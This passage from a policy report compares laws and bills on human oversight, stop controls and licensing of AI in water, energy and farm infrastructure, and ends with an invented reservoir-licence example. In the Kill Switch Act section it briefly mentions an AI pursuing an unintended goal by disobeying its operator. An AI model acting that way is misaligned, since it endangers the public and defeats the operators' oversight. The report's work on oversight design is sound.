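K-water's dosing software appears to meet both parts of the definition, because it is in a listed field and a wrong chlorine dose could endanger people. Software that only schedules the plant's office lighting would not. The Act doesn't name farming, forestry or wildlife, although the government can add fields by decree.

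For high-impact AI, an organisation must make a risk management plan, explain the AI's results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people manage and supervise the system, and keep documents on its safety measures. It must check beforehand whether its AI is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer.

The Act covers energy and water more directly than the EU's does, because it has no "safety component" test. But its supervision duty is much less specific, with no mention of a stop button, a safe state or which actions need approval. K-water's software makes decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one, so supervision has to mean watching the system.

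The duties fall on "AI business operators", which develop and supply AI or offer products and services that use it. The Act defines users separately. A waterworks that buys dosing software for its own plant could argue that it is only a user, in which case the duties would fall on its supplier.

Enforcement is mild. The science ministry can investigate and order an organisation to stop or correct a violation, and an organisation that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. In the EU, a company that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

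### How Montana dropped a duty to build a stop control

The first draft of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), or SB 212, would have required much of what a good stop control needs. The draft was mainly meant to protect people's right to own and use computers, but it also contained four duties for deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure. Lawmakers later removed three of these duties and weakened the fourth.

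| Subject | Draft as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the AI | Ability to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No duty |
| Effects of a shutdown | Deployer considers how a full shutdown could disrupt the infrastructure | No duty |
| Fallback | A plan to keep operating without the AI | No duty |
| Risk management policy | Required; deployer reviews it annually and tests it | Required after the AI is deployed; no review or test |

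The draft did not define "reasonable", but the word's meaning would have depended on the equipment. On a canal that overflows 40 minutes after a wrong gate movement, a stop that takes an hour would hardly be reasonable. The draft also accounted for the harm a shutdown can cause, which many kill-switch proposals do not.

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that the governor signed the amended bill on 16 April 2025. The remaining duty appears in the Montana Code Annotated (2025) as *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*. The deployer's policy must be "reasonable" and take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law also lists "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A plan made under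 federal requirements also counts.

A waterworks could start letting an AI control its pumps before it writes the policy, since the act sets no deadline. The waterworks doesn't have to send the policy to anyone, and the act contains no penalty for failing to write one.

The law also covers fewer systems than the draft. According to MultiState, the state's definition of critical infrastructure has 22 categories, including power plants and water systems. But the law requires the policy only if the AI makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and the Montana Legislature didn't define that term. The law excludes AI that performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one, much as the EU's Article 6 does. It also excludes software that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, if an acceptable-use policy prohibits unlawful content. A chatbot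 that advises a control room could therefore fall outside the law even if operators accept everything it recommends.

The change could make later regulation harder too. The act requires any government restriction on the lawful private use of computers that infringes rights to property and free expression to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. MultiState notes that this is the strictest test American courts apply and is very hard for governments to meet. The draft listed the ability to shut down infrastructure AI and return to human control as one such interest, but the enacted version lists only the making of a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a Montana city could still try to require a stop control at a private power plant, but it would have to defend the rule without that explicit support.

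The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, told Pluribus News that most states were regulating AI out of fear and making it "unfair to business". A flexible policy costs a small rural utility less than a prescribed design, but the duties that lawmakers removed would have added little work for a well-run plant, because any utility that depends on an AI needs a way to run without it.

### California's attempt to require approval

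California's SB 833 would have required people to approve AI actions in critical infrastructure. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows how the bill's scope changed.

| Version | Who has to approve the AI's actions | Exceptions | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Not specified; the bill only states an intent to ban AI plans made or carried out without human oversight | None | None |
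| March 2025 | State agencies in charge of critical infrastructure | Existing systems that a pause would destabilise | None |
| 7 July 2025 | The same agencies, if the AI could materially affect the infrastructure | The same | Within 4 hours to 14 days, depending on the harm |
| 17 July 2025 | State agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to infrastructure | Any system for which the agency's oversight staff find prior approval substantially disruptive | None |

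The Senate passed the March version on 3 June 2025 by 37 votes to 0, according to CalMatters. The press release *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, gives the vote as 36 to 0.

Because the bill covered only state agencies, it left out most of the organisations that supply Californians with power and water. A Senate analysis discusses an AI tool that searches documents at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, for example, but the bill would not have applied there because the plant's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, is owned by investors. The bill may also not have covered the grid operator CAISO, a nonprofit corporation that plans to use AI to manage outages. It would have mattered more for the state's own dams and canals.

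The final exception was much wider than the first. An agency's staff could decide that approval was too disruptive and replace it with a periodic review of past actions. The bill did not specify how often this review had to happen or which actions could never qualify. Some exception was necessary for actions that cannot wait, but this wording allowed an agency to treat a reservoir release that could wait for hours in the same way as an emergency response. The bill could have solved the same problem with less risk by basing the exception on how long an action can wait and excluding irreversible actions that can wait.

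In its analysis *SB 833* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presents the exception as necessary flexibility. It also reports arguments on both sides. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure and that a serious accident would cost far more than the bill. Transparency Coalition.ai said the bill would keep human judgement central to critical systems.

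Industry groups led by TechNet opposed the reporting rules, arguing that reports could expose trade secrets, that tight deadlines would distract staff from fixing the problem, and that the rules were too vague about who had to report. The bill's author removed the rules, partly because they could conflict with other bills. The committee concluded that this seemed to settle the industry's main objection, though CalMatters still lists the groups as opponents.

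Neither side's arguments in the analysis cover how well reviewers would catch errors. The bill required annual training for oversight staff and an annual assessment of the AI and the oversight arrangements. It did not require a test with inserted errors, a stop control or a rollback plan.

The cost estimates grew as the bill advanced. In May 2025 the state's Department of Technology expected to spend about $933,000 a year. By August it expected to spend $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that, according to *SB 833* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations. The Office of Emergency Services expected initial costs of $4.6 million and then $2.6 million a year, for six staff, training and software. The committee thought the total for all agencies could reach tens of millions of dollars a year.

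These figures are uncertain because nobody knew how many systems the bill would cover. The state's fire department already had people overseeing its AI tools but couldn't estimate what this cost. In a separate survey of 204 state bodies, all 198 that replied reported having no high-risk automated decision systems. The privacy committee's staff found this hard to reconcile with the wide use of AI in California's infrastructure. The survey used a different definition, centred on decisions about people, but its result is still a reason to be wary of laws that rely on agencies to classify their own systems.

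The appropriations committee set the bill aside in August 2025 and held it on 13 August 2026, so it never reached a vote of the full Assembly. Agencies would have had to comply by 1 July 2026, a date that had already passed when the committee held the bill. The two-year session's deadline for passing bills was 31 August, so a lawmaker would have to introduce the proposal again.

### Kill-switch bills in Congress

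The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require some companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026.

A company would be covered only if it met all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, or a system that incorporates one.
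- It makes this technology available to others, for instance as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

A water company that uses a large language model to plan its pumping would meet the first condition but not the others, because its income comes from selling water and it doesn't offer the model to anyone. A small dosing model like K-water's would not meet the first condition either. As written, the bill regulates model developers and large AI suppliers, though the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could eventually extend them to more companies.

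It could still affect utilities. After certain incidents, the department could order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. These include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and an AI pursuing an unintended goal, for example by disobeying its operator in critical infrastructure. A faulty agent at one waterworks could therefore lead to the shutdown of a model that many others use.

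The bill addresses part of this danger. When the department writes the general rules, it must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as graduated responses such as slowing the model down or moving services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. However, the section on emergency orders requires only that the response be proportionate to the incident. The developer must notify users as far as practicable, with no minimum notice. It can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the bill gives utilities no appeal of their own.

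Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out a government order itself. The government would not get its own switch or access to developers' servers, and a company that refused an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

Senator John Kennedy has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it quickly on 16 September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected that an open-ended rule could affect AI throughout the economy, including software that analyses drug prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could add delay. The developer, not the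 government, would be responsible for using the switch, so on Kennedy's description this bill is also aimed at developers rather than utilities.

Neither bill had become law by early October. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted in mid-September that the House was about to break until after the November elections, which made quick action unlikely. Of the proposals WLRN describes, the Stop Rogue AI Act may be the most relevant to utilities. Its sponsors had announced it but not yet introduced it. They want NIST to develop guidelines for tracking an organisation's AI agents and monitoring what those agents do.

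After SB 833 stalled, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that sets up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide, The Indian Express (2026) reports. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that required one. As the newspaper describes it, the order gives utilities no new duties.

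### Duties by jurisdiction

In this table, "none" means that the AI-specific text contains no such duty. Other laws may still require one.

| Law or bill | Approval | Stop | Rollback | Testing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; duties start on 2 December 2027 | Human oversight, but no approval of each action at utilities | A stop button or similar procedure that halts the AI in a safe state | Staff must be able to reverse an output; no duty to restore the physical system | Provider tests the system before it enters use | Provider reports serious incidents within 15 days, or 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure |
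| South Korea's AI Basic Act, high-impact systems; in force | Human supervision, but no approval of each action | None | None | No specific test; the organisation keeps records of its safety measures | No incident reports specific to high-impact systems |
| Montana's SB 212; in force | None | None; the first draft required one | None | None; the first draft required tests of the fallback plan | None |
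| California's SB 833; not enacted | State agencies approve each action, unless this is too disruptive | None | None | Annual assessment | Annual summary to the Department of Technology |
| US AI Kill Switch Act; not enacted | None | Large AI suppliers must be able to shut down their systems | Rules may require a move to a backup system or earlier version | None | Supplier reports incidents within 15 days |
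| US AI Emergency Button Act, as its sponsor describes it; not enacted | None | Developers must build a kill switch | None | None | None |

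## Choosing restrictions on where AI may act

Many regulators can restrict AI through permits, safety orders and licence conditions without a new AI law. They have seven main tools, which they can combine.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it costs | How a regulator checks it | How a deployer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named functions | Mistakes where no realistic error rate would be acceptable | Any benefit of AI in those functions, even after the AI improves | Inspect which equipment the AI's accounts can control | Give the function another name |
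| Licence for each function and site | Use at sites where nobody has tested the AI | Fees, staff time and months of delay | Compare the AI's permissions with the licence | Change the AI gradually after approval |
| Limit on size or area | Very large single accidents | Efficiency of large installations | Read meters, river gauges and position logs | Run many small sites side by side |
| Seasonal or emergency suspension | Mistakes when harm is greatest or the AI has least experience | The AI's help when it might be most useful | Compare the AI's command log with public warnings | Rely on a gauge that reads low |
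| Required human presence | Accidents that someone nearby can see and stop | Wages, and danger to the person | Visit unannounced | Give one person too many machines |
| Mandatory drills | Stop controls that work only on paper | Staff time, and some risk during the drill | Choose the date and attend | Rehearse with the best crew |
| Cap on sites that depend on one model | Failures at many sites at once | Some sites must use a worse or dearer model | Keep a register of models and data sources | Buy the same model under several names |

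A ban on "AI" invites arguments about what counts as AI. European rules on algorithmic trading avoid this by covering any computer algorithm that sets part of a trading order, such as its timing, price or quantity. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, adds that the rules still apply when a trader authorises each order, because an algorithm has set its terms. A similar definition would stop a dam owner from avoiding a ban on autonomous water releases by having an operator click "approve" every time.

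A ban on every computer algorithm would prohibit the digital relays that already protect power lines. A regulator could instead ban software that engineers can't assess with existing functional-safety methods. This ban would allow the relays, and it would stop applying to any technology once engineers had a method to assess it.

### California's rule that tractors need a driver

Since 1977, California has required self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as Hampton of the California Farm Bureau quotes the rule. The state wanted to prevent rollovers and stop people jumping off moving machines, according to the farm news service Agri-Pulse.

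An exception lets the operator stand beside slow equipment. *OSHSB Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Review* (2019), from the Cal/OSHA Standards Board, which sets California's workplace safety rules, lists the conditions. Among other things, the operator must be within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls and the machine may go no faster than 2 miles an hour. Together, these two conditions limit how far the machine can travel before the operator reaches the brake. If that takes two seconds, a machine at 2 miles an hour travels about 1.8 metres, while one at 8 miles an hour would travel about 7 metres, which could be too far to save someone in its path.

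The Cal/OSHA Standards Board has twice refused to change the rule for driverless tractors. It first refused in May 2019, when the workplace safety regulator Cal/OSHA had found a "dearth of empirical study" on the safety of autonomous equipment, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. In August 2021 Cal/OSHA let two employers in Northern California try a self-driving tractor under set conditions for up to five years, according to the board's staff. The tractor's maker, Monarch, petitioned for a general change to the rule that December. In 2022 the board acknowledged that the technology might cut emissions and make workers safer, but several members objected that farmworkers' unions had no part in the trial, Agri-Pulse reported. The board refused the petition, calling new rules premature.

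A regulator that refuses permission for lack of evidence can also prevent anyone from gathering it. California's trial of driverless tractors was a sensible way to address this problem, but a trial with two employers can't reveal much about rare accidents, and the people most at risk had no say in how it measured safety. Experience from states that already allow these tractors could provide some of the missing evidence.

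Agri-Pulse reported that Cal/OSHA later dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles and that the board set up an advisory committee. A Cal/OSHA memo allowed driverless machines only where no workers are in the danger zone, which in effect meant empty fields. The agency's later plan for wider use met strong resistance. *Flash Report*, from the trade newsletter Cal-OSHA Reporter, argues that delay also harms safety, because more automation means fewer people in the fields to suffer heat illness and injuries. That depends on which job the machine replaces, since a driverless tractor protects the driver from a rollover but doesn't take fruit pickers out of the heat.

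The California rule suits AI in machines whose danger is visible and close by. But an operator beside a reservoir gate can't see children playing in the river 3 kilometres downstream, and someone standing in an irrigated field can't see salt building up in the soil.

### Remote supervision of autonomous machines in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets machinery safety rules from January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and warns of danger. The supervisor can use it only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are operating. The machine must be unable to run if the supervisory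 function is inactive.

Restricting the supervisor's commands limits the damage that a panicked supervisor or an intruder can do. The machine's own control system must also carry out its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. Both measures would also work well for a spraying robot or a remote console for an irrigation gate.

The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", though, so a machine can run while its supervisor is looking at something else. Its section on the supervisory function also doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise. If each machine needs attention 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a supervisor with five machines will have at least two needing attention at once 8 per cent of the time, and a supervisor with ten will 26 per cent of the time. National authorities could set a limit, because they may add rules to protect workers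 while machines are in use, provided these don't require changes to the machines.

The regulation doesn't cover farm and forestry tractors that have their own EU approval rules, but it does cover machinery mounted on them. It gives wildlife little protection. An autonomous machine must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or be able to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles that could create a danger, or both. The regulation doesn't require it to avoid a bird's nest that poses no danger to people or the machine. Environmental rules are stricter for pesticide sprayers. The operator must be able to stop spraying immediately, and the design must prevent the chemical from drifting into the surroundings and from leaking while spraying is stopped.

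### Limits and kill functions in energy trading

Trading software can affect a power grid indirectly, for example by selling electricity that a battery then has to deliver. Two sets of European rules apply, and only one explicitly requires a kill function.

Article 5a of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1227/2011* (2011), added in 2024, requires algorithmic traders in wholesale electricity and gas markets to set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders, test and monitor their systems, and plan for failures. It doesn't mention a kill function. Traders must notify the national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, of their algorithmic trading. The national regulator can ask for details of their strategies, limits and tests, and traders must keep records for five years.

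That requirement comes from the financial rules, which cover derivatives such as many electricity futures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately and identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each. Before deploying an algorithm, the firm must limit the number, price and value of orders, among other things. ESMA notes that the rules also bind some exchange members that don't need authorisation as investment firms, so an energy company may have to follow them.

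The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading exchanges to have a second kill function, which cancels a member's orders if, for example, the member can't do so itself or a regulator has ordered a suspension. A grid operator could have the same power to stop a battery fleet, provided the batteries reduce their output gradually.

The kill function, which cancels unexecuted trading orders, would also work well for an AI's queued commands. It is less useful once a command has been carried out, because a flood can't be reversed the way an exchange can sometimes revoke completed trades. The stress-test rule for investment firms transfers badly. It requires them to test their systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. If the highest river flow in a dry half-year was 15 cubic metres a second, a dam tested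 at 30 could still be unprepared for a flood of 200.

ESMA's guidance on changes to algorithms is more useful for physical equipment. It warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. If a dosing model's doses rise by 2 per cent at each monthly retraining, they will be 27 per cent higher after a year, but a rule that requires a new test only when doses change by 5 per cent from the previous version will never apply. The regulator should therefore require a comparison with the version it approved. ESMA also expects firms to be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent, which is just as important for a utility.

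Controls vary even with these rules. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' checks on outgoing orders. Most firms had such checks, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust.

### What regulators can see

Energy traders have to report their orders and trades to ACER, so it can search for suspicious patterns without site visits. It still had 453 possible breaches of all kinds under review at the end of June 2026, and it is adapting its surveillance to algorithmic trading (ACER, 2026). At a workshop that month, almost three-quarters of those who voted agreed that such trading requires more automated surveillance, according to ACER's summary. No comparable central record exists for the commands that AI sends to pumps and gates.

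One difficulty for a regulator that relies on licences is finding the AI, as audits in New York illustrate. City & State (2026) reports that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools three years after the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, criticised its oversight of AI. If a city can't list the tools its own agencies use, a state regulator is unlikely to know what hundreds of utilities have installed.

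Enforcing conditions is also difficult. An older audit by the comptroller's office, not about AI, found that New York's Department of Public Service had not properly monitored the conditions the state imposed on utilities. Newsday reports that the department sometimes lacked the necessary equipment, and that some orders were ambiguous and set no consequences for breaking them. A condition such as "maintain appropriate human oversight" would be similarly ambiguous, and much harder to enforce than "stop the AI within two minutes in a drill that an inspector attends."

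A regulator should estimate the workload before it requires licences. If 300 waterworks each use AI for three functions, and each use needs a licence that takes 40 hours a year to supervise, the regulator needs 36,000 hours a year, or about 22 full-time inspectors. With four inspectors, it could supervise about 165 licences. It could require the waterworks to register all 900 uses, which takes little staff time, and license only the most dangerous ones.

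Companies may see no benefit in declaring their uses of AI and leave them off the register. The regulator can make this riskier by comparing the register with suppliers' customer lists and by treating any unregistered AI as a breach, even if it caused no harm.

### Nuclear levels, cat traps and cloud seeding

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, AI gives people information. At the second, it works with them on decisions. At the third, it makes decisions under human supervision, and at the highest, it makes them without human intervention. The Commission expects to examine uses of AI more closely as autonomy rises.

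These levels help a regulator decide how much evidence to ask for, but they don't measure what a mistake could do. An AI that feeds fish and one that releases water from a dam could both be at the third level. Licensing therefore also needs to take into account the time available, how far the action's effects reach and how reversible they are. Nuclear regulation is also expensive, and a farm with one robot couldn't pay for a comparable review.

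The Felixer's permit conditions, which include a two-week trial without poison, are a closer model for small machines. Testing at the site makes sense because the risk depends on which native animals live there.

But how much evidence a two-week trial provides depends on how often protected animals pass the device. At a busy site with ten passes a day, the device would record 140. If it made no mistakes and the passes were independent, its error rate would probably be below about 2 per cent. At a site with two passes a day, the error rate could still be 10 per cent after a trial with no mistakes. A better permit would require a minimum number of passes by each protected species. Where the animals are too rare to reach that number in two weeks, it would require a longer trial or ban arming the device.

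Cloud seeding programmes offer a model for when to suspend AI actions. Operators release particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds to produce more snow or rain. Programmes in western American states such as Colorado and Utah have criteria for stopping, for instance when the snowpack is far above normal or the authorities warn of floods or avalanches. The operator can't easily evade a trigger that depends on public measurements and warnings. The snowpack criterion is also based on the snow accumulated over a winter, so it can stop seeding months before the snow melts and causes a flood. A regulator could similarly suspend AI-controlled irrigation when an aquifer falls to a set level.

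Stopping is simpler for cloud seeders than for most AI, because nobody has to take over their work. If an AI that controls a reservoir gate is suspended, someone still has to operate the gate. The suspension also adds a handover just before a storm, so the suspension criteria should apply early enough for staff to take over in calm conditions.

### Capping how many sites depend on one model

A cap limits how much can fail at once, but it may increase the average number of failures. Suppose 40 waterworks can choose between two dosing models. The better one malfunctions one day in 1,000 and the other one day in 500. A malfunction affects every plant that uses the model.

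| | All 40 plants use the better model | 20 plants use each model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant failures per 1,000 days, on average | 40 | 60 |
| All 40 plants fail together | Once in 1,000 days | Once in 500,000 days, if the models fail independently |

The cap causes 50% more failures, so it is worthwhile only if the region can cope with 20 plants failing but not with 40. If neighbouring plants could supply clean water whether 20 or 40 failed, the regulator should let every plant use the better model.

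The gain also disappears if both models share a weakness, which may happen even when they come from different companies. The register should therefore record each product's base model and data sources, and the regulator should test both products with the same faulty readings before counting them as separate. On a power grid, the cap should be in megawatts instead of sites, because one large battery can affect the grid more than 1,000 small ones.

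### Prohibition, rules by outcome, or existing law

Supporters of banning an AI system until it is proven safe argue that the company knows its system best and should have to provide the evidence. They add that people living below a dam bear a risk while the company keeps most of the reward. Their case is strongest where a mistake is irreversible, and weaker where current practice already kills people, as with tractors driven by humans.

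The cost of waiting can be calculated. Imagine that a driverless tractor has an 80 per cent chance of saving five lives a year in a state and a 20 per cent chance of costing ten, and that two years of use would show which. If the regulator approves it everywhere and withdraws it after two years if it proves dangerous, the average result over ten years is

0.8 × 5 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 × 2 = 36 lives saved

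If the regulator instead allows a two-year trial on a few farms and approves the tractor only if it proves safe, the result is

0.8 × 5 × 8 = 32 lives saved

Waiting for the trial saves four fewer lives on average than immediate approval. But if the dangerous version would kill 25 people a year instead of ten, immediate approval would save only 30 lives on average, and the trial would be better. The two options are equal at 20 deaths a year.

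This comparison assumes that a small trial provides as much evidence as general use, which favours the trial. It also assumes that the harm ends when the regulator withdraws the machine, which favours immediate approval. But withdrawal may be politically impossible once farms have sold their old tractors, and it would come too late if the harm were the loss of a species.

Rules by outcome set a required result, such as a range of water pressures, and let the company choose how to achieve it. They don't go out of date when the technology changes, and they cost careful companies little. They work well for water pressure, which a gauge measures within seconds and an operator can correct. Rare disasters are harder to regulate this way because a dangerous AI can operate for years without causing one. An AI with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a fatal flood has an 82 per cent chance of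 causing none in 20 years.

Others would rely on existing sector law. Inspectors in each sector know the equipment, and the law already binds companies whatever software they use. The grid's rules on who must follow whose instructions need little change to cover AI. But old laws can leave gaps or impose restrictions that nobody designed for the new technology. In reviewing Monarch's petition, the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's staff found that federal rules didn't specifically address autonomous farm equipment and that California's rules for self-driving vehicles applied only on public roads. The 1977 rule still covered Monarch's tractors, although it was written for tractors with drivers.

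Existing law is the best starting point, since a regulator can enforce it now. The regulator can add rules based on outcomes where harm shows quickly and staff can reverse it. Prohibition is justified for irreversible actions, but it should allow for limited trials, or the regulator will never learn whether it is still necessary. Releasing water from a reservoir can fall under outcome rules or prohibition, depending on how much water the AI may release and how fast.

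### A licence for an AI that controls reservoir releases

In this invented example, a water company applies to let an AI set the releases from a reservoir above a town. The company normally releases about 5 cubic metres a second, and the river's fish need at least 2. People often wade across a ford 20 minutes downstream. The company asks to let the AI release up to 20 cubic metres a second at any time of year, without an operator's approval.

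The regulator asks for an inventory of every command the AI's account can send and finds that the account can open the gate fully, releasing 90 cubic metres a second, enough to flood the town. The regulator won't consider the application until a separate checker limits the account to the range in the licence.

The company ran the AI in shadow mode from April to September, so the trial included no winter floods. Engineers found two faults in 3,600 decisions, which puts the failure rate below about 0.17 per cent if the decisions were independent. At 20 decisions a day, a rate of 0.17 per cent would still mean about 12 faults a year, so the licence has to keep the harm from each one tolerable.

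**The rate of change.** Each additional cubic metre a second of flow raises the water at the ford by 4 centimetres. The regulator allows an increase of 1 cubic metre a second every 15 minutes. In drills, staff take up to 45 minutes to notice a fault and stop the AI. In that time, a faulty AI could make four increases, at 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes, and raise the river by 16 centimetres. The water at the ford would keep rising for another 20 minutes, so the company must also install an alarm there. Decreases have to be slower, to give fish time to leave the shallows.

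An AI that released 8 cubic metres per second around the clock would not break any limit on rate, but it could waste the summer's water. The regulator therefore caps total releases under AI control at 3.6 million cubic metres in any seven days. After a normal week, an AI with this fault would reach the cap in a little over two days, having wasted about 580,000 cubic metres. Fallback control would then take over.

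| Licence condition | How the regulator checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may release 2 to 8 m³/s alone, and up to 12 with an operator's approval; engineers control anything higher | Its own river gauge below the dam; approval records | Suspension until the company has found the cause |
| Every 15 minutes, increases of at most 1 m³/s and decreases of at most 0.5 | The same gauge | The same |
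| At most 3.6 million m³ in any seven days | Total flow at the gauge | Fallback control for the rest of the week |
| No AI control from October to March, during a public flood warning, or when the reservoir is nearly full | The command log, compared with weather warnings and lake levels | A fine, and human approval of every release next season |
| Two stop drills a year, one of them unannounced and at night | An inspector chooses the date and attends | Human approval of every release until staff pass |
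| A comparison with the licensed version after every change to the AI | A sample of past decisions that the regulator keeps | A new application if more than 5 per cent of decisions differ |

The company objects that the winter suspension covers half the year, including the storms in which better forecasts could save the most water. The regulator lets the AI run in shadow mode through the winter and will reconsider the suspension once the company has results from real storms and a varied set of simulated floods. Until then, the AI may advise the engineers.

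The regulator's gauge records how much water passed, so the licence doesn't rely on the company's log for that. But the gauge can't show whether the AI or an operator ordered a release, so the company has to send its log to the regulator every day, before it knows which days an inspector will examine. Rain and side streams also affect the gauge, so inspectors should investigate large differences between the gauge and the log and ignore small ones.

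The operators of two other dams upstream of the ford may apply later. If each of the three dams could add 4 cubic metres a second before staff stopped a fault, and all three surges arrived together, the river would rise by about 48 centimetres instead of 16. The regulator therefore sets a total limit for the whole river and reserves the right to reduce the first company's share when it licenses the second dam. It also applies the limit on the rate of change to the first dam's conventional controls, because ordinary software that opened the gate by mistake, as happened at Cleveland Dam, would endanger people at the ford just as much.
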